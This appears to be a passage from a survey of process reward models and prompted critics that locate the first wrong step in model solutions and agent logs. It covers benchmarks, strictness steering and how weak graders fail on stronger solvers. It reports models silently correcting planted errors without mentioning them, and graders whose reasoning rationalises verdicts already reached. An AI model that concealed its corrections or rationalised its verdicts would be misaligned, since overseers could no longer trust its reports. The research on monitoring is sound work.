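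Because the last probability depends on all the earlier ones, solutions labelled only as right or wrong overall can help train the scores for individual steps. Gan and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a fifth of PRM800K plus many such solutions. It scored 65.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 58.3 with only the step labels and 56.2 with only the whole-solution labels. Setting the repair probability to zero lowered the score by only 1.3 points, which makes sense because ProcessBench tests only whether a model finds the first error. The method uses far fewer step labels than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM but scores about eight points lower.

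*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses no step labels and instead distils a general model's existing judging ability into a PRM. There is little reason to expect such a PRM to recognise errors that the general model could not.

### General models as critics

A prompted critic needs no training. Zheng and colleagues asked each model to review the solution and finish with the index of the first wrong paragraph. The alternative is to ask the model for a verdict on every step and take the first step marked "incorrect". *ScalePRM* (2025) does this in two ways, one with bare verdicts and one with a written rationale before each verdict.

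Each approach has done better in some tests. GPT-4 did better on BIG-Bench Mistake when it judged each step separately than when it read the whole solution and named a step. But Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, who developed the GPRM critics, report the reverse for GPT-4.1 on logs of AI agents' actions. It found the right step in 28.0% of cases when asked directly for the first error, compared with 12.0% using a brute-force search and 18.7% using a binary search.

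False alarms may explain part of the difference. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, independently of one another. It will pass a flawless ten-step solution about 60% of the time (0.95^10), but a flawless thirty-step one about 21%. False alarms can also make the grader name too early a step in a flawed solution, since it has to accept every step before the error to reach it. Judging steps separately is therefore most likely to work when solutions are short and each step is easy to check, as in BIG-Bench Mistake.

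A grader that judges a step without seeing what follows is also likely to reject steps that make sense only later, such as exploratory ideas. When Zhang, Jiao and colleagues withheld the later steps from their grader, it gave an incorrect step number in 37.6% of cases, compared with 15.7% when it could see them.

Prompted critics also fail for reasons largely unrelated to spotting errors. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models on the two Olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench. Changing a few words of the instructions could shift the F1 score by three or four points. Some outputs contained no usable verdict because the model had started solving the problem itself, repeated itself in a loop, or reached its length limit. With a 14-billion-parameter model, accurate reviews were typically under 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words),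 while inaccurate ones were especially common at around 7,000 to 8,000. A prompted critic can therefore score low because it did not finish the task, even if it could have recognised the error.

### Critics trained to reason first

Khalifa and colleagues fixed most of these failures with very little training. They had QwQ-32B-Preview review solutions from PRM800K step by step, and kept 1,000 reviews that were short enough, followed the format and agreed with the human label on every step. These reviews contained about 8,000 step labels. The researchers then trained several models, including QwQ, to write similar reviews, and called the trained models ThinkPRM.

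In one review, ThinkPRM grades a solution about a 4 by 2 by 2 block with a unit cube cut from a corner. The solution states that the surface area stays at 40. ThinkPRM checks this step by working out that the cut removes three unit faces and exposes three new ones, and concludes that the step is correct. A PRM that outputs only a score gives an overseer no such reasoning to check.

On ProcessBench, ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher than PRMs built on the same models and trained on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K. The smallest critic, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored more than 70 points higher than its prompted version. Such a large gain from 1,000 examples probably came more from learning to finish a review and state a verdict than from learning mathematics. The human labels also mattered more than one would expect from only 8,000 of them, because they determined which reviews to keep.

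*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets the critic run code. For each step, the critic writes an analysis and a short program to test the step, reads the program's output, and then answers yes or no to whether the step is correct. The probability of "yes" is the step's score. Code reliably checks arithmetic and algebra, but it helps less when a proof omits a case.

GenPRM's training labels come from sampling, with a change meant to catch wrong steps from which the solver can still recover. Zhao and colleagues divide the success rate after a step by the success rate before it, and count the step as correct only if the ratio is at least 0.8. If 60% of continuations succeed before a step and 30% after it, the ratio is 0.5 and the step counts as wrong, although it would be correct under Math-Shepherd's hard labeling. But a true statement that leads the solver in an unhelpful direction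 can also fail the test.

QwQ-32B then wrote the analyses and programs, and the researchers discarded the 51% of solutions on which its verdicts disagreed with the sampled labels. That left about 23,000 training examples. GenPRM-7B scores 74.3 on ProcessBench in the comparison by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues. When it reviews each step several times and the scores are averaged, it surpasses the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, which scores 78.3.

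*DeepCritic* (2025) trains the critic to question its own first judgement. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critiques each step, writes a second, deeper critique that takes the first into account, and then merges the two. A smaller model learns from the merged critiques and then from reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts.

GPRM, the 2026 critic by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, judges each step with its own earlier verdicts and the later steps in its input. It checks whether the step fits what came before, whether later steps use it sensibly, whether it is valid in itself, and whether it still helps solve the problem. It was trained first on a stronger model's analyses of solutions with inserted errors, then with reinforcement learning on hard examples from PRM800K. GPRM scores 74.3 with 4 billion parameters and only 75.8 with 14 billion. Both versions also transferred to agent logs without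 further training, and the larger one found the first error there 54.0% of the time.

### Small trained graders and large prompted ones

Small trained graders beat much larger prompted models on ProcessBench, provided the prompted models are from 2024 and do not reason at length.

| Grader | Parameters | Training for grading | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 7 billion | Sampled labels | 31.5 |
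| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 7 billion | Sampled labels, filtered by a judge | 73.5 |
| GenPRM | 7 billion | 23,000 written reviews | 74.3 |
| GPRM | 4 billion | Written reviews, then reinforcement learning | 74.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | None | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 72 billion | None | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | None | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, without extended reasoning | 14 billion | None | 71.6 |
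| o1-mini | Undisclosed | None | 87.9 |

The advantage of trained graders disappears against newer general models. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, with extended reasoning and no training as a grader, came within a point of GPRM-4B and GenPRM-7B. OpenAI's o1-mini beat every trained grader in the table by more than ten points. Specialised training seems to have given small models an early version of an ability that general reasoning models later acquired without it.

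The small graders also had help from larger models. A 72-billion-parameter judge filtered the labels for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote GenPRM's training reviews. Both methods relied on problems with known answers. The small graders' scores show that a small model can learn to apply a larger model's judgement with less compute, but not that it can judge work that no available teacher could judge.

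A grader's score also depends on whose solutions it checks. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was trained on solutions by the Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. Two of those models wrote 768 of the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, or about 23%, and other Qwen and Llama models wrote the rest, so the PRM had already seen the style and typical mistakes of some of the solvers in the test. LSR-Ben has a wider mix of solvers and subjects. There, the 72-billion-parameter version of the PRM scored less than half what it did on ProcessBench and fell behind Qwen3-32B, a general model less than half its size.

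Shao and colleagues tested a weak grader on a stronger solver, but they measured how well it helped select answers, not whether it could locate errors. They used a 7-billion-parameter PRM to help choose among a 70-billion-parameter solver's answers, and this did worse than taking the most common answer. A 70-billion-parameter PRM helped significantly when the solver had 7 billion parameters. These were 2023 models with unfiltered labels, so a better small grader might do more, but a good average score on ProcessBench would not be enough to show that.

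### Strictness

Two graders with the same knowledge can still name different steps if one is quicker to reject. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) calls a grader's general tendency to accept or reject steps its strictness. A grader that is too lenient misses errors, and one that is too strict rejects sound work. Changing a PRM's score threshold directly changes its strictness. A critic has no such threshold, but its prompt can make it stricter or more lenient.

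The researchers noticed that when Qwen3-8B graded solutions wrongly, its written reasoning often seemed to justify a verdict it had already reached. In one case, the solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and Qwen3-8B repeated the wrong result without recalculating it. The researchers suspected that the model had accepted the step before writing about it, so they looked for a trace of that decision in its hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text internally at each point.

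One study took flawed solutions that a critic model wrongly accepted in some of 16 attempts and correctly rejected in others. For each attempt, it recorded the critic's hidden state at the paragraph break just before the critic discussed the wrong step. The difference between the average state before correct rejections and the average before mistaken acceptances gave a direction in which to push the hidden state to make the critic stricter. A similar comparison on flawless solutions gave a direction for making it more lenient.

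Shifting the hidden state at every paragraph break changed the verdicts. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, Qwen3-8B passed up to a third fewer flawed solutions when shifted in the strict direction, and rejected up to 56.5% fewer flawless ones when shifted in the lenient direction. The effect was concentrated around layer 22 of the model's 36. In the algebra example, the stricter critic recalculated the expression and found x + 59. This suggests that the model could already find some of the errors it missed.

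Applying the adjustment to every solution trades one kind of mistake for the other, much as moving a PRM's threshold does. To avoid this, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict from the hidden state whether a solution is correct, and used the prediction to choose the direction of the adjustment. They made no adjustment at paragraph breaks where the hidden state already pointed in that direction. This raised Qwen3-8B's ProcessBench score from 69.9 to 72.3. A majority vote over four attempts scores about the same but takes four times the computation.

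Voting does not correct a grader that is consistently too lenient. On the frontier-model proofs in Hard2Verify, a vote over eight attempts raised the share of flawless solutions that Qwen3-8B passed from 78.6% to 92.1%. The share of first errors it located rose only from 18.0% to 18.8%, and the adaptive adjustment raised that share to 21.5%. Either excess leniency accounts for only a small part of this grader's failures on stronger models' work, or this method can correct only a small part of that leniency.

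### Errors that models correct silently

A reasoning model may also detect an error without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' reasoning and let the models continue. In one case, a 32-billion-parameter model carried the error through to a conclusion of $20, then gave the correct answer, $18, without commenting on the change.

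On grade-school problems with a planted error, three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters gave the right answer without openly correcting the error in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error openly in 42.7% of cases and silently in 20.1%.

Phan and colleagues tested two other explanations for silent correction. One was that the models had memorised the answers, but silent correction also occurred on newly written problems. The other was that the models ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again, but silent correction persisted when the researchers hid the question. Even without the question, a model could have recalculated the answer from numbers in the faulty reasoning, in which case silent correction would be closer to re-solving the problem than to noticing an error.

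The researchers then compared hidden states from answers that followed corrupted reasoning with those from answers that followed sound reasoning. They call the average difference a critique vector. The words most closely associated with it include "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly". Adding the vector to the hidden states of models acting as graders raised the share of ProcessBench errors they located by about 5 points, and subtracting it lowered that share. With the vector added, Qwen3-4B also passed slightly fewer flawless solutions, so some of the gain may come from stricter grading.

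Silent correction was much rarer with errors the models made themselves. On ordinary grade-school and competition problems, the researchers found that models whose reasoning had gone wrong still reached the right answer in at most about 11% of cases, and some models never did. These natural errors often reflect something the model does not know, unlike a planted slip such as 3 + 4 = 6, which it could easily have avoided. A weak grader checking a stronger solver is more likely to face natural errors, so the 5-point gain on ProcessBench is a better guide to how much the critique vector can help it than the high recovery rates on planted slips.

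## Why finding the step is harder than noticing an error

A grader can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason, but to locate the first error, it must accept every earlier step and reject the one that contains the error. Graders therefore usually detect more errors than they locate, both on Olympiad proofs and on the physics solutions described earlier. If a grader names a correct step instead, an overseer who checks that step will find nothing wrong and may conclude that the solution is sound.

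### Errors that surface later

A wrong step can look sound until a later step exposes it. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* gives an example from medicine. The problem is to identify what is damaging the pancreatic islet cells of a 10-year-old boy who recently developed diabetes and needs daily insulin. Step 2 of the solution commits to a cause without support. Steps 3 and 4 correctly describe the genes and immune cells involved in type 1 diabetes. Step 5 then mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", an obvious error, since furosemide is a diuretic and beta cells produce insulin. A grader that checked each step only against the earlier ones picked step 5 as the first error instead of step 2.

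The paper, from September 2026, proposes a method called Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), which prompts an ordinary language model and needs no training. PRO divides a solution into blocks and checks each one in two directions. The forward check asks whether block i follows from the problem and the earlier blocks, and gives I_i = 1 if it does and 0 if not. The outgoing check asks whether block i is a valid basis for block i+1, and gives O_i = 1 or 0 in the same way. Blocks that pass the first check and fail the second form the mismatch set:

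M = {i : I_i = 1 and O_i = 0}

A grader that only checks forward stops at the first block with I_i = 0. With both checks, it stops at the first block that either fails the forward check or belongs to M:

forward rejection = min {i : I_i = 0}

exposure = min ({i : I_i = 0} ∪ M)

The paper's first theorem is that exposure never comes later than forward rejection. This follows from taking a minimum over a larger set, and would hold even if the outgoing check gave random answers. An earlier flag is not necessarily better. If block 3 is correct but block 4 misuses it, block 3 fails the outgoing check and block 4 fails the forward check. The combined rule then stops at block 3, one block too early, whereas the forward check alone would have stopped at block 4.

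PRO therefore treats a mismatch as a reason to look more closely. It works in three stages:

1. It runs both checks on the blocks.
2. Where there is a mismatch, it splits the block and its successor into smaller units and checks them again. If the finer reading resolves the conflict, it drops the flag.
3. It draws up a list of at most five blocks where the error may have started, including the block it flagged. It rewrites each candidate, tests whether the repaired block passes the checks, and uses the results to choose the most likely origin.

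The third stage is essential. In a test with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the full method located 68.1% of first errors. Without the third stage it located 44.9%, fewer than the 56.3% it located with none of the three additions (the outgoing check, the finer reading and the choice among candidates). Exposing inconsistencies earlier made the method worse at locating first errors unless it also identified which block had caused the inconsistencies.

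PRO's gains over Graph of Verification, which only checks forward, were small on those grade-school problems. Across four models, location F1 calculated from the published rates changed by between −0.2 and +1.1 points. With Qwen2.5-32B, the two methods located the same share of errors. With the 72-billion-parameter version, PRO located 76.8% of errors, compared with 71.0% for Graph of Verification, but it passed 90.7% of flawless solutions, compared with 97.4%.

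On 450 medical solutions, half of them with an inserted error, PRO located 8 to 15 percentage points more of the errors but correctly accepted 2 to 11 points fewer of the flawless solutions. F1 rose with all four models, but even the best model located only 42% of the errors. Inserted errors also tend to leave inconsistencies, which may help the outgoing check. On an arithmetic task of adjustable length, PRO scored slightly lower than Graph of Verification on the shortest problems (98.4 against 99.4) and higher on the longest (56.5 against 46.6). This fits the idea that looking ahead helps more when more steps follow an error, although both methods scored over 40 points lower on the longest problems than on the shortest.

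A grader's wrong verdict on one step can also lead it to misjudge later ones. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built ReasonDiag, a tool that splits reasoning into sentences and works out which earlier sentences each one relies on. It checks facts with web searches and logic with a formal solver. Of its false alarms, 44.48% were propagated errors, in which the tool wrongly flagged an early statement and then flagged later sentences that depended on it.

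In one case, the early statement was that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on). This is true; for example, 3 + 4 = 10 − 3. But the tool took a similar, non-equivalent claim from the web search as a refutation, which led to a run of 18 flagged sentences. Because these cascades began with the tool's mistakes, the 44.48% does not measure how often a solver's errors spread. An overseer who can see the dependencies could clear all 18 flags by checking one statement, but if the task is to name the first error, the initial false alarm is enough to make the answer wrong.

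### False alarms in long solutions

False alarms add up when a grader judges each step separately. A grader that wrongly rejects only 2% of sound steps will pass a flawless 50-step solution 36% of the time (0.98^50), if its mistakes are independent. To pass 90% of such solutions, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.2% per step.

False alarms make a grader less likely to locate the error in a flawed solution, but not less likely to reject the solution. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and the 40th of 50 steps is wrong. The grader must accept 39 sound steps before it reaches the error, which happens 45% of the time (0.98^39). If it then catches the error 90% of the time, it names the right step in about 41% of attempts (0.45 × 0.90). But it rejects the solution at least 95% of the time, because a false alarm on a sound step also counts as a correct rejection.

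Real false alarms are not independent, as ReasonDiag's long runs of flags show. If they cluster in a few solutions, more flawless solutions will pass than this calculation suggests.

### Reasoning that doubles back

The meaning of "first error" is less clear when a solver repairs its own mistakes. Chen and colleagues describe a 97-step solution to an arithmetic problem in which the solver wrote that it needed to borrow from the thousands digit but did not reduce that digit. Borrowing mistakes led to impossible values, such as a digit equal to 10, and each time the solver went back and adjusted earlier digits. Several of these repairs succeeded, but the final answer still depended on an error.

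A solver may correct its own mistakes later in a trace, so a grader that reports the first mistake may point to one that no longer matters. To find the first one that still matters, the grader has to read ahead and work out which mistakes the solver never fixed.

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a test of error detection in long reasoning traces. It has 1,236 traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The researchers chose traces that automatic checks had marked as probably wrong. GPT-4 grouped the steps of each trace into sections, one per subtask, with an average of 16 per trace.

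Annotators then recorded whether each section starts a new strategy, whether it helps reach the answer, whether it contains an error, and whether the solver reflects on its earlier work and does so correctly. For a section with an error, they also gave the number of the first wrong step, an explanation and a correction. According to Chen and colleagues, the labels leave out errors that the solver may have corrected later. About 68% of the solvers' reflections did not lead to the right answer.

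DeltaBench's main score is an F1 over all wrong sections, so it is not comparable with ProcessBench's location F1. GPT-4-turbo scored highest on DeltaBench, with 40.8, and o1-mini, which scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, got 19.9. He et al. also reported how often some graders found the first error and how often they found any error.

| Grader | Any error | First error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 69.2% | 57.0% |
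| GPT-4o | 50.9% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.4% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.8% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.7% | 22.3% |

Prompted critics did worse on longer traces, and their performance dropped markedly between traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and traces of 4,000 to 7,000. The performance of process reward models (PRMs) varied less with length because they score sections in order, but they scored lower overall than the best critics. Most models were best at recognising calculation errors and worst at recognising a poor choice of strategy. A bad strategy may contain no false statement, so the grader has little to test.

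These graders date from early 2025 or before, and some of their low scores came from failing to do the task. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes ignored the instructions for reviewing a trace, and o1-preview tended to assume that a trace was correct without checking it thoroughly. The prompt still made a large difference for GPT-5, a later model. Chen and colleagues relabelled 13 DeltaBench traces sentence by sentence, including errors that the solver had corrected. GPT-5 found 66% of the wrong sentences when they asked it for a yes-or-no verdict on each one, but only 4% when they used a version of DeltaBench's prompt. These figures are rough because there were so few traces, but a 16-fold difference is unlikely to be chance.

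### What counts as a step, and as an error

Those 13 traces contain 2,030 sentences, or about 156 each, while traces in DeltaBench average 16 sections. A grader that identifies the right section may therefore leave an overseer with about ten sentences to search. Finer steps would narrow the search but create more opportunities for false alarms and near misses. He and colleagues chose sections partly because annotators found it hard to judge so many small steps, some of which contributed little to the argument. Solvers can also choose the boundaries themselves, for example by splitting a proof into modules.

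Gaps in justification are harder to locate than false statements. In one trace from Chen and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1 was asked how many at-bats the New York Yankee with the most walks in the 1977 season had that year. It first recalled some statistics with phrases such as "I'm not sure", then later treated them as established without finding new evidence. One annotator could mark the initial recall as the first error, while another could accept it as a guess and mark the first step that relied on it as a fact.

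In the same trace, the solver gathered facts about another player, Roy White, and then stopped considering him without making the comparison the question required. This error is an omission, so no sentence contains it, and a step number can only indicate where the comparison should have been.

A stricter standard does not settle such cases. ReasonDiag's formal solver rejects a step if it contains even a minor logical leap or an unstated assumption. The tool found 80% of the wrong sentences in the relabelled traces, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were actually wrong. Most leaps in ordinary reasoning are harmless, so if a grader flags them all, the overseer still has to decide which ones matter.

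### Agents' action logs

Similar problems arise when the solver is an agent, a model that carries out a task by searching the web, running code or using other tools. Its log records actions and their results as well as reasoning. Some actions, such as deleting a file or sending an email, cannot be undone, so finding the first mistake early can prevent harm.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 logs from five agents, ranging from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, with expert labels for all 8,509 steps. A step gets +1 if it is correct and useful, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. The neutral label exists because agents often have to explore an unfamiliar environment. Once an agent makes a mistake, the steps that depend on it also get −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated subtask. Two experts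 labelled each log and agreed on 89.1% of the steps.

The best of 20 graders, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended reasoning, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of logs. Fan and colleagues suggest that one early mistake leads to a series of later ones, and that it is easier to see that the later steps are wrong than to find the cause. Their labelling rule would strengthen this effect, because a grader that notices the problem late still gets credit for the dependent steps it marks as wrong.

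Part of the 16-point gap, however, comes from how the two measures are scored. Step accuracy gives partial credit within a log, while first-error accuracy is all or nothing. If a grader labelled each step correctly 81.6% of the time, independently, it would label all of the first five steps correctly in only 36% of logs. First-error accuracy also counts an error-free log as a success if the grader flags nothing. Llama-3.2-3B, a weak grader, scored slightly higher on first errors (37.5%) than on steps (35.3%). The gap therefore does not directly measure how much harder it is to locate an error.

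For both models, first-error accuracy fell more than step accuracy when the tasks were harder. When Gemini 3 Flash Preview worked without extended reasoning, its step accuracy fell only from 76.7% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several articles, to 73.8% on GAIA, a set of harder research tasks. Its first-error accuracy fell from 70.0% to 53.2%. For the much weaker Qwen3-4B, step accuracy fell from 58.6% to 35.8% and first-error accuracy from 59.2% to 29.2%.

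*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier test, *Who&When*, built from 184 logs of failed tasks from systems in which several agents work together. The grader must name the agent responsible and the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If an agent runs a pointless search at step 2 and misreads a table at step 6, step 2 is the first mistake, but step 6 may be the decisive one. The grader therefore has to judge what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The three experts who labelled the logs spent 84 hours on them and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

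With GPT-4o as the grader, and averaged over the test's settings, the best method for naming the agent at fault read the whole log at once and was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for naming the faulty step judged the steps in order and was right 14.2% of the time. On the shorter logs, which have at most ten steps, GPT-4o named the right step at most 13.5% of the time when it read the whole log, while choosing a step at random would succeed 19.1% of the time. This is why *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends reporting only a grader's lead over rules that ignore the content, such as always naming the last step. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at naming the step was close to zero.

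Later graders do better. *ReCast* (2026) reports that three newer models judging steps in order found 30% to 32% of decisive errors in the shorter logs and 17% to 21% in the longer ones, where GPT-4o had found 7% to 9%. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max on all 184 logs. The ranges below cover these three models.

| Method | Exact step | Within three steps |
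|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 15–18% | 61–73% |
| Judge steps in order | 22–27% | 59–61% |
| Binary search | 32–38% | 61–65% |
| DeFA | 49–53% | 69–72% |

DeFA, Deng and colleagues' method, first maps which steps use information from which earlier ones. It then picks out suspicious steps, traces their sources and effects, and checks whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed. In one log, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the number of films they share as five instead of six. The table at step 12 includes the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, but the comparison at step 16 leaves it out, so DeFA correctly identifies step 16 as the mistake.

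Tracing dependencies with DeFA roughly tripled the share of exact answers compared with reading the whole log, but it changed the share of answers within three steps of the right one much less. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading the whole log did slightly better on that looser measure. The models could often get close to the right step without DeFA, which mainly helped them distinguish the cause from the steps around it. Some of the near misses are luck, though, because three steps is a wide margin in a ten-step log.

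Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a successor with inserted errors. DeFA found 76% to 80% of them, and the same models found 68% to 72% just by reading the whole log. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, showed that some of these errors can be identified from their wording alone. In the logs of two agent systems, a simple classifier found 95% to 100% of the errors using the words of one step at a time, without comparing steps.

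On AFTraj, a test that mixes inserted and natural errors, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1, which could compare steps, found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The two kinds of error also came largely from different tasks, which may account for much of the classifier's drop. Even so, a grader that scores well on inserted errors may only have learned to recognise how they are worded.

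## What happens when the solver improves and the grader does not

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou et al., September 2025) measured how a solver's strength affects its grader. Fifteen models solved the same problems, and each then graded solutions by all 15, including its own. The paper scored whether graders detected wrong solutions, not whether they located the first wrong step.

### Fifteen solvers and fifteen graders

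The fifteen models were GPT-4o and fourteen open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The problems included 2,347 in mathematics (grade-school to Olympiad level), 1,196 college-level knowledge questions, and 901 that test reasoning in ordinary language. The graders saw no reference answers. Each wrote out its reasoning and then gave a verdict of correct or incorrect.

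A strong solver fails mostly on hard problems, while a weak one also fails on easy ones, so comparing their errors directly would be misleading. For the catch rates, Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only the problems that every solver got wrong at least once in its sampled attempts. They drew one wrong solution per solver for each problem, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results. For the pass rates, they did the same with problems that every solver got right at least once.

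On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Nearly every grader's catch rate fell as the solvers got stronger, in all three subject areas. The graders mostly passed more than 70% of correct solutions, and this share rose towards 100% for the strongest solvers. A grader that passes almost every correct solution but catches only 17% of the wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of about 58%.

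Qwen2.5-72B is a stronger solver than Llama-3.1-8B but a weaker one than Qwen3-32B. On one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40% and Qwen3-32B about 60%. That gap is small compared with the one an overseer of a superhuman system would face.

Faulty answer keys may account for part of the fall. If a problem's official answer is wrong, every solver is likely to fail it at least once, so the problem stays in the set. A strong solver's "wrong" solutions to it may well be right, and a grader that accepts them appears to have missed an error. But such problems would have to be very common to explain a 51-point fall.

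Zhou and colleagues found the same trend with a much larger grader, Qwen3-235B, and with two other prompts, one telling the grader to solve the problem first and the other telling it to check the solution step by step. Two Qwen3 models with extended reasoning also caught fewer errors as the solvers improved, although their catch rates seem to have fallen less.

### Wrong solutions with no visible slips

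Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to the kinds of mistakes that stronger solvers make. In one of their examples, Paul and Jesse each choose a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the solver must find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both choose 2, which has probability 1/36, or if both choose odd primes, which has probability 25/36, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

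Llama-3.1-8B listed these cases correctly and wrote that a 2 and an odd prime give an odd sum. It then added the probabilities of all the cases, including that one, and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, rejected the solution and worked out the correct answer.

GPT-4o made a different mistake in its third step, where it stated that both numbers must be odd because there is only one even prime. It overlooked the possibility that both people choose 2. The rest of its solution follows from that claim and ends in 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution and repeated the false claim in its review. It had solved the problem itself while grading Llama's solution, but it did not apply the same check when the solution contained no obvious conflict.

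To see whether this pattern was general, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for three kinds of surface error: self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. Stronger solvers made these errors less often. This supports the explanation, but GPT-4.1-mini may overlook these errors in well-written solutions, which would make the decline look steeper than it is. A more direct test would compare the catch rates for a single solver's wrong solutions with and without surface errors.

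Graders may also be more lenient toward stronger solvers, because they passed more of those solvers' correct solutions as well as more of their wrong ones. They may treat a clear, consistent solution as a sign that the answer is right, which it usually is when the solver is strong. If so, a stricter prompt or threshold could help them catch some of the errors they miss.

### Does a better grader help?

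A natural response to a stronger solver is to use a stronger grader. Zhou and colleagues found that graders' balanced accuracy, averaged over all problems, rose steadily with their own solve rates. But the benefit depended on problem difficulty, which they measured by the average solve rate of all 15 models.

On problems of medium difficulty (average solve rates between 40% and 50%), grading accuracy rose with solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems (average solve rates between 10% and 30%), grading accuracy rose at first and then levelled off at around 65%. On the group of hard problems where Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, the two models graded almost equally well. Zhou and colleagues suggest that neither could solve enough of these problems for its extra ability to help.

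Graders depend on their solving ability partly because they often work out their own answer and compare it with the solver's. In another of the study's examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball back. Bob's bag briefly holds six balls, two of them the same colour, so the chance that the bags end up with the same contents is 2/6, or 1/3. A small solver, Qwen2.5-3B, got this right. GPT-4o, as grader, got 1/5 and rejected the solution.

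Such mistakes mainly lower the pass rate. In 39.1% of its false rejections on hard problems, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own attempt at the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grader errors in model training, reports that the false rejections reached 49.0% of correct solutions on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest. The catch rate showed no such trend, except in the graders with extended reasoning, which caught more errors on easier problems.

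A grader that compares the solver's answer with its own can do worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the grader always chooses a wrong one. It will reject every correct solution. When the solver is also wrong, the two will choose the same wrong option about half the time, so the grader will catch only about half of the errors. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 0% and 50%, or 25%. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why some graders scored below 50% on hard language-reasoning problems.

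A grader that can solve a problem can still miss someone else's mistake on it. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly all the mathematics problems in the easiest group, yet their grading accuracy differed by about 10 points.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test of advanced proofs, found a similar mismatch between the errors a much newer model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, made and the errors it missed. When it wrote proofs, 43.6% of its 94 failures came from choosing the wrong strategy or misreading the problem. When it graded proofs, only about 10% of the invalid ones it missed had errors of that kind, and most of the rest had faults in reasoning or structure. The grading figure also depends on the mix of errors in the proofs it graded, so it does not show how likely the model was to miss each kind.

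Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's lead over Qwen2.5-7B in the share of errors caught narrowed as the solvers improved, so the stronger grader had the smallest advantage where an overseer would need it most. On language reasoning with the strongest solver, both graders caught fewer than half of the errors, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more than GPT-4o.

### What filtering achieves

Suppose an overseer discards every solution that the grader rejects. Let a be the share of solutions that are correct before filtering, c the catch rate and p the pass rate. The share of accepted solutions that are wrong is then

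(1 − a)(1 − c) / [(1 − a)(1 − c) + a × p]

The table below applies this to two solvers that each produce 100 solutions. The first is right 50% of the time and the second 80%. The catch rates are the two that Qwen2.5-72B achieved, and the assumed pass rate is 95% for both.

| | Weaker solver | Stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong solutions | 50 / 50 | 80 / 20 |
| Catch rate | 68% | 17% |
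| Accepted: correct / wrong | 47.5 / 16 | 76 / 16.6 |
| Rejected: correct / wrong | 2.5 / 34 | 4 / 3.4 |
| Wrong share before filtering | 50% | 20% |
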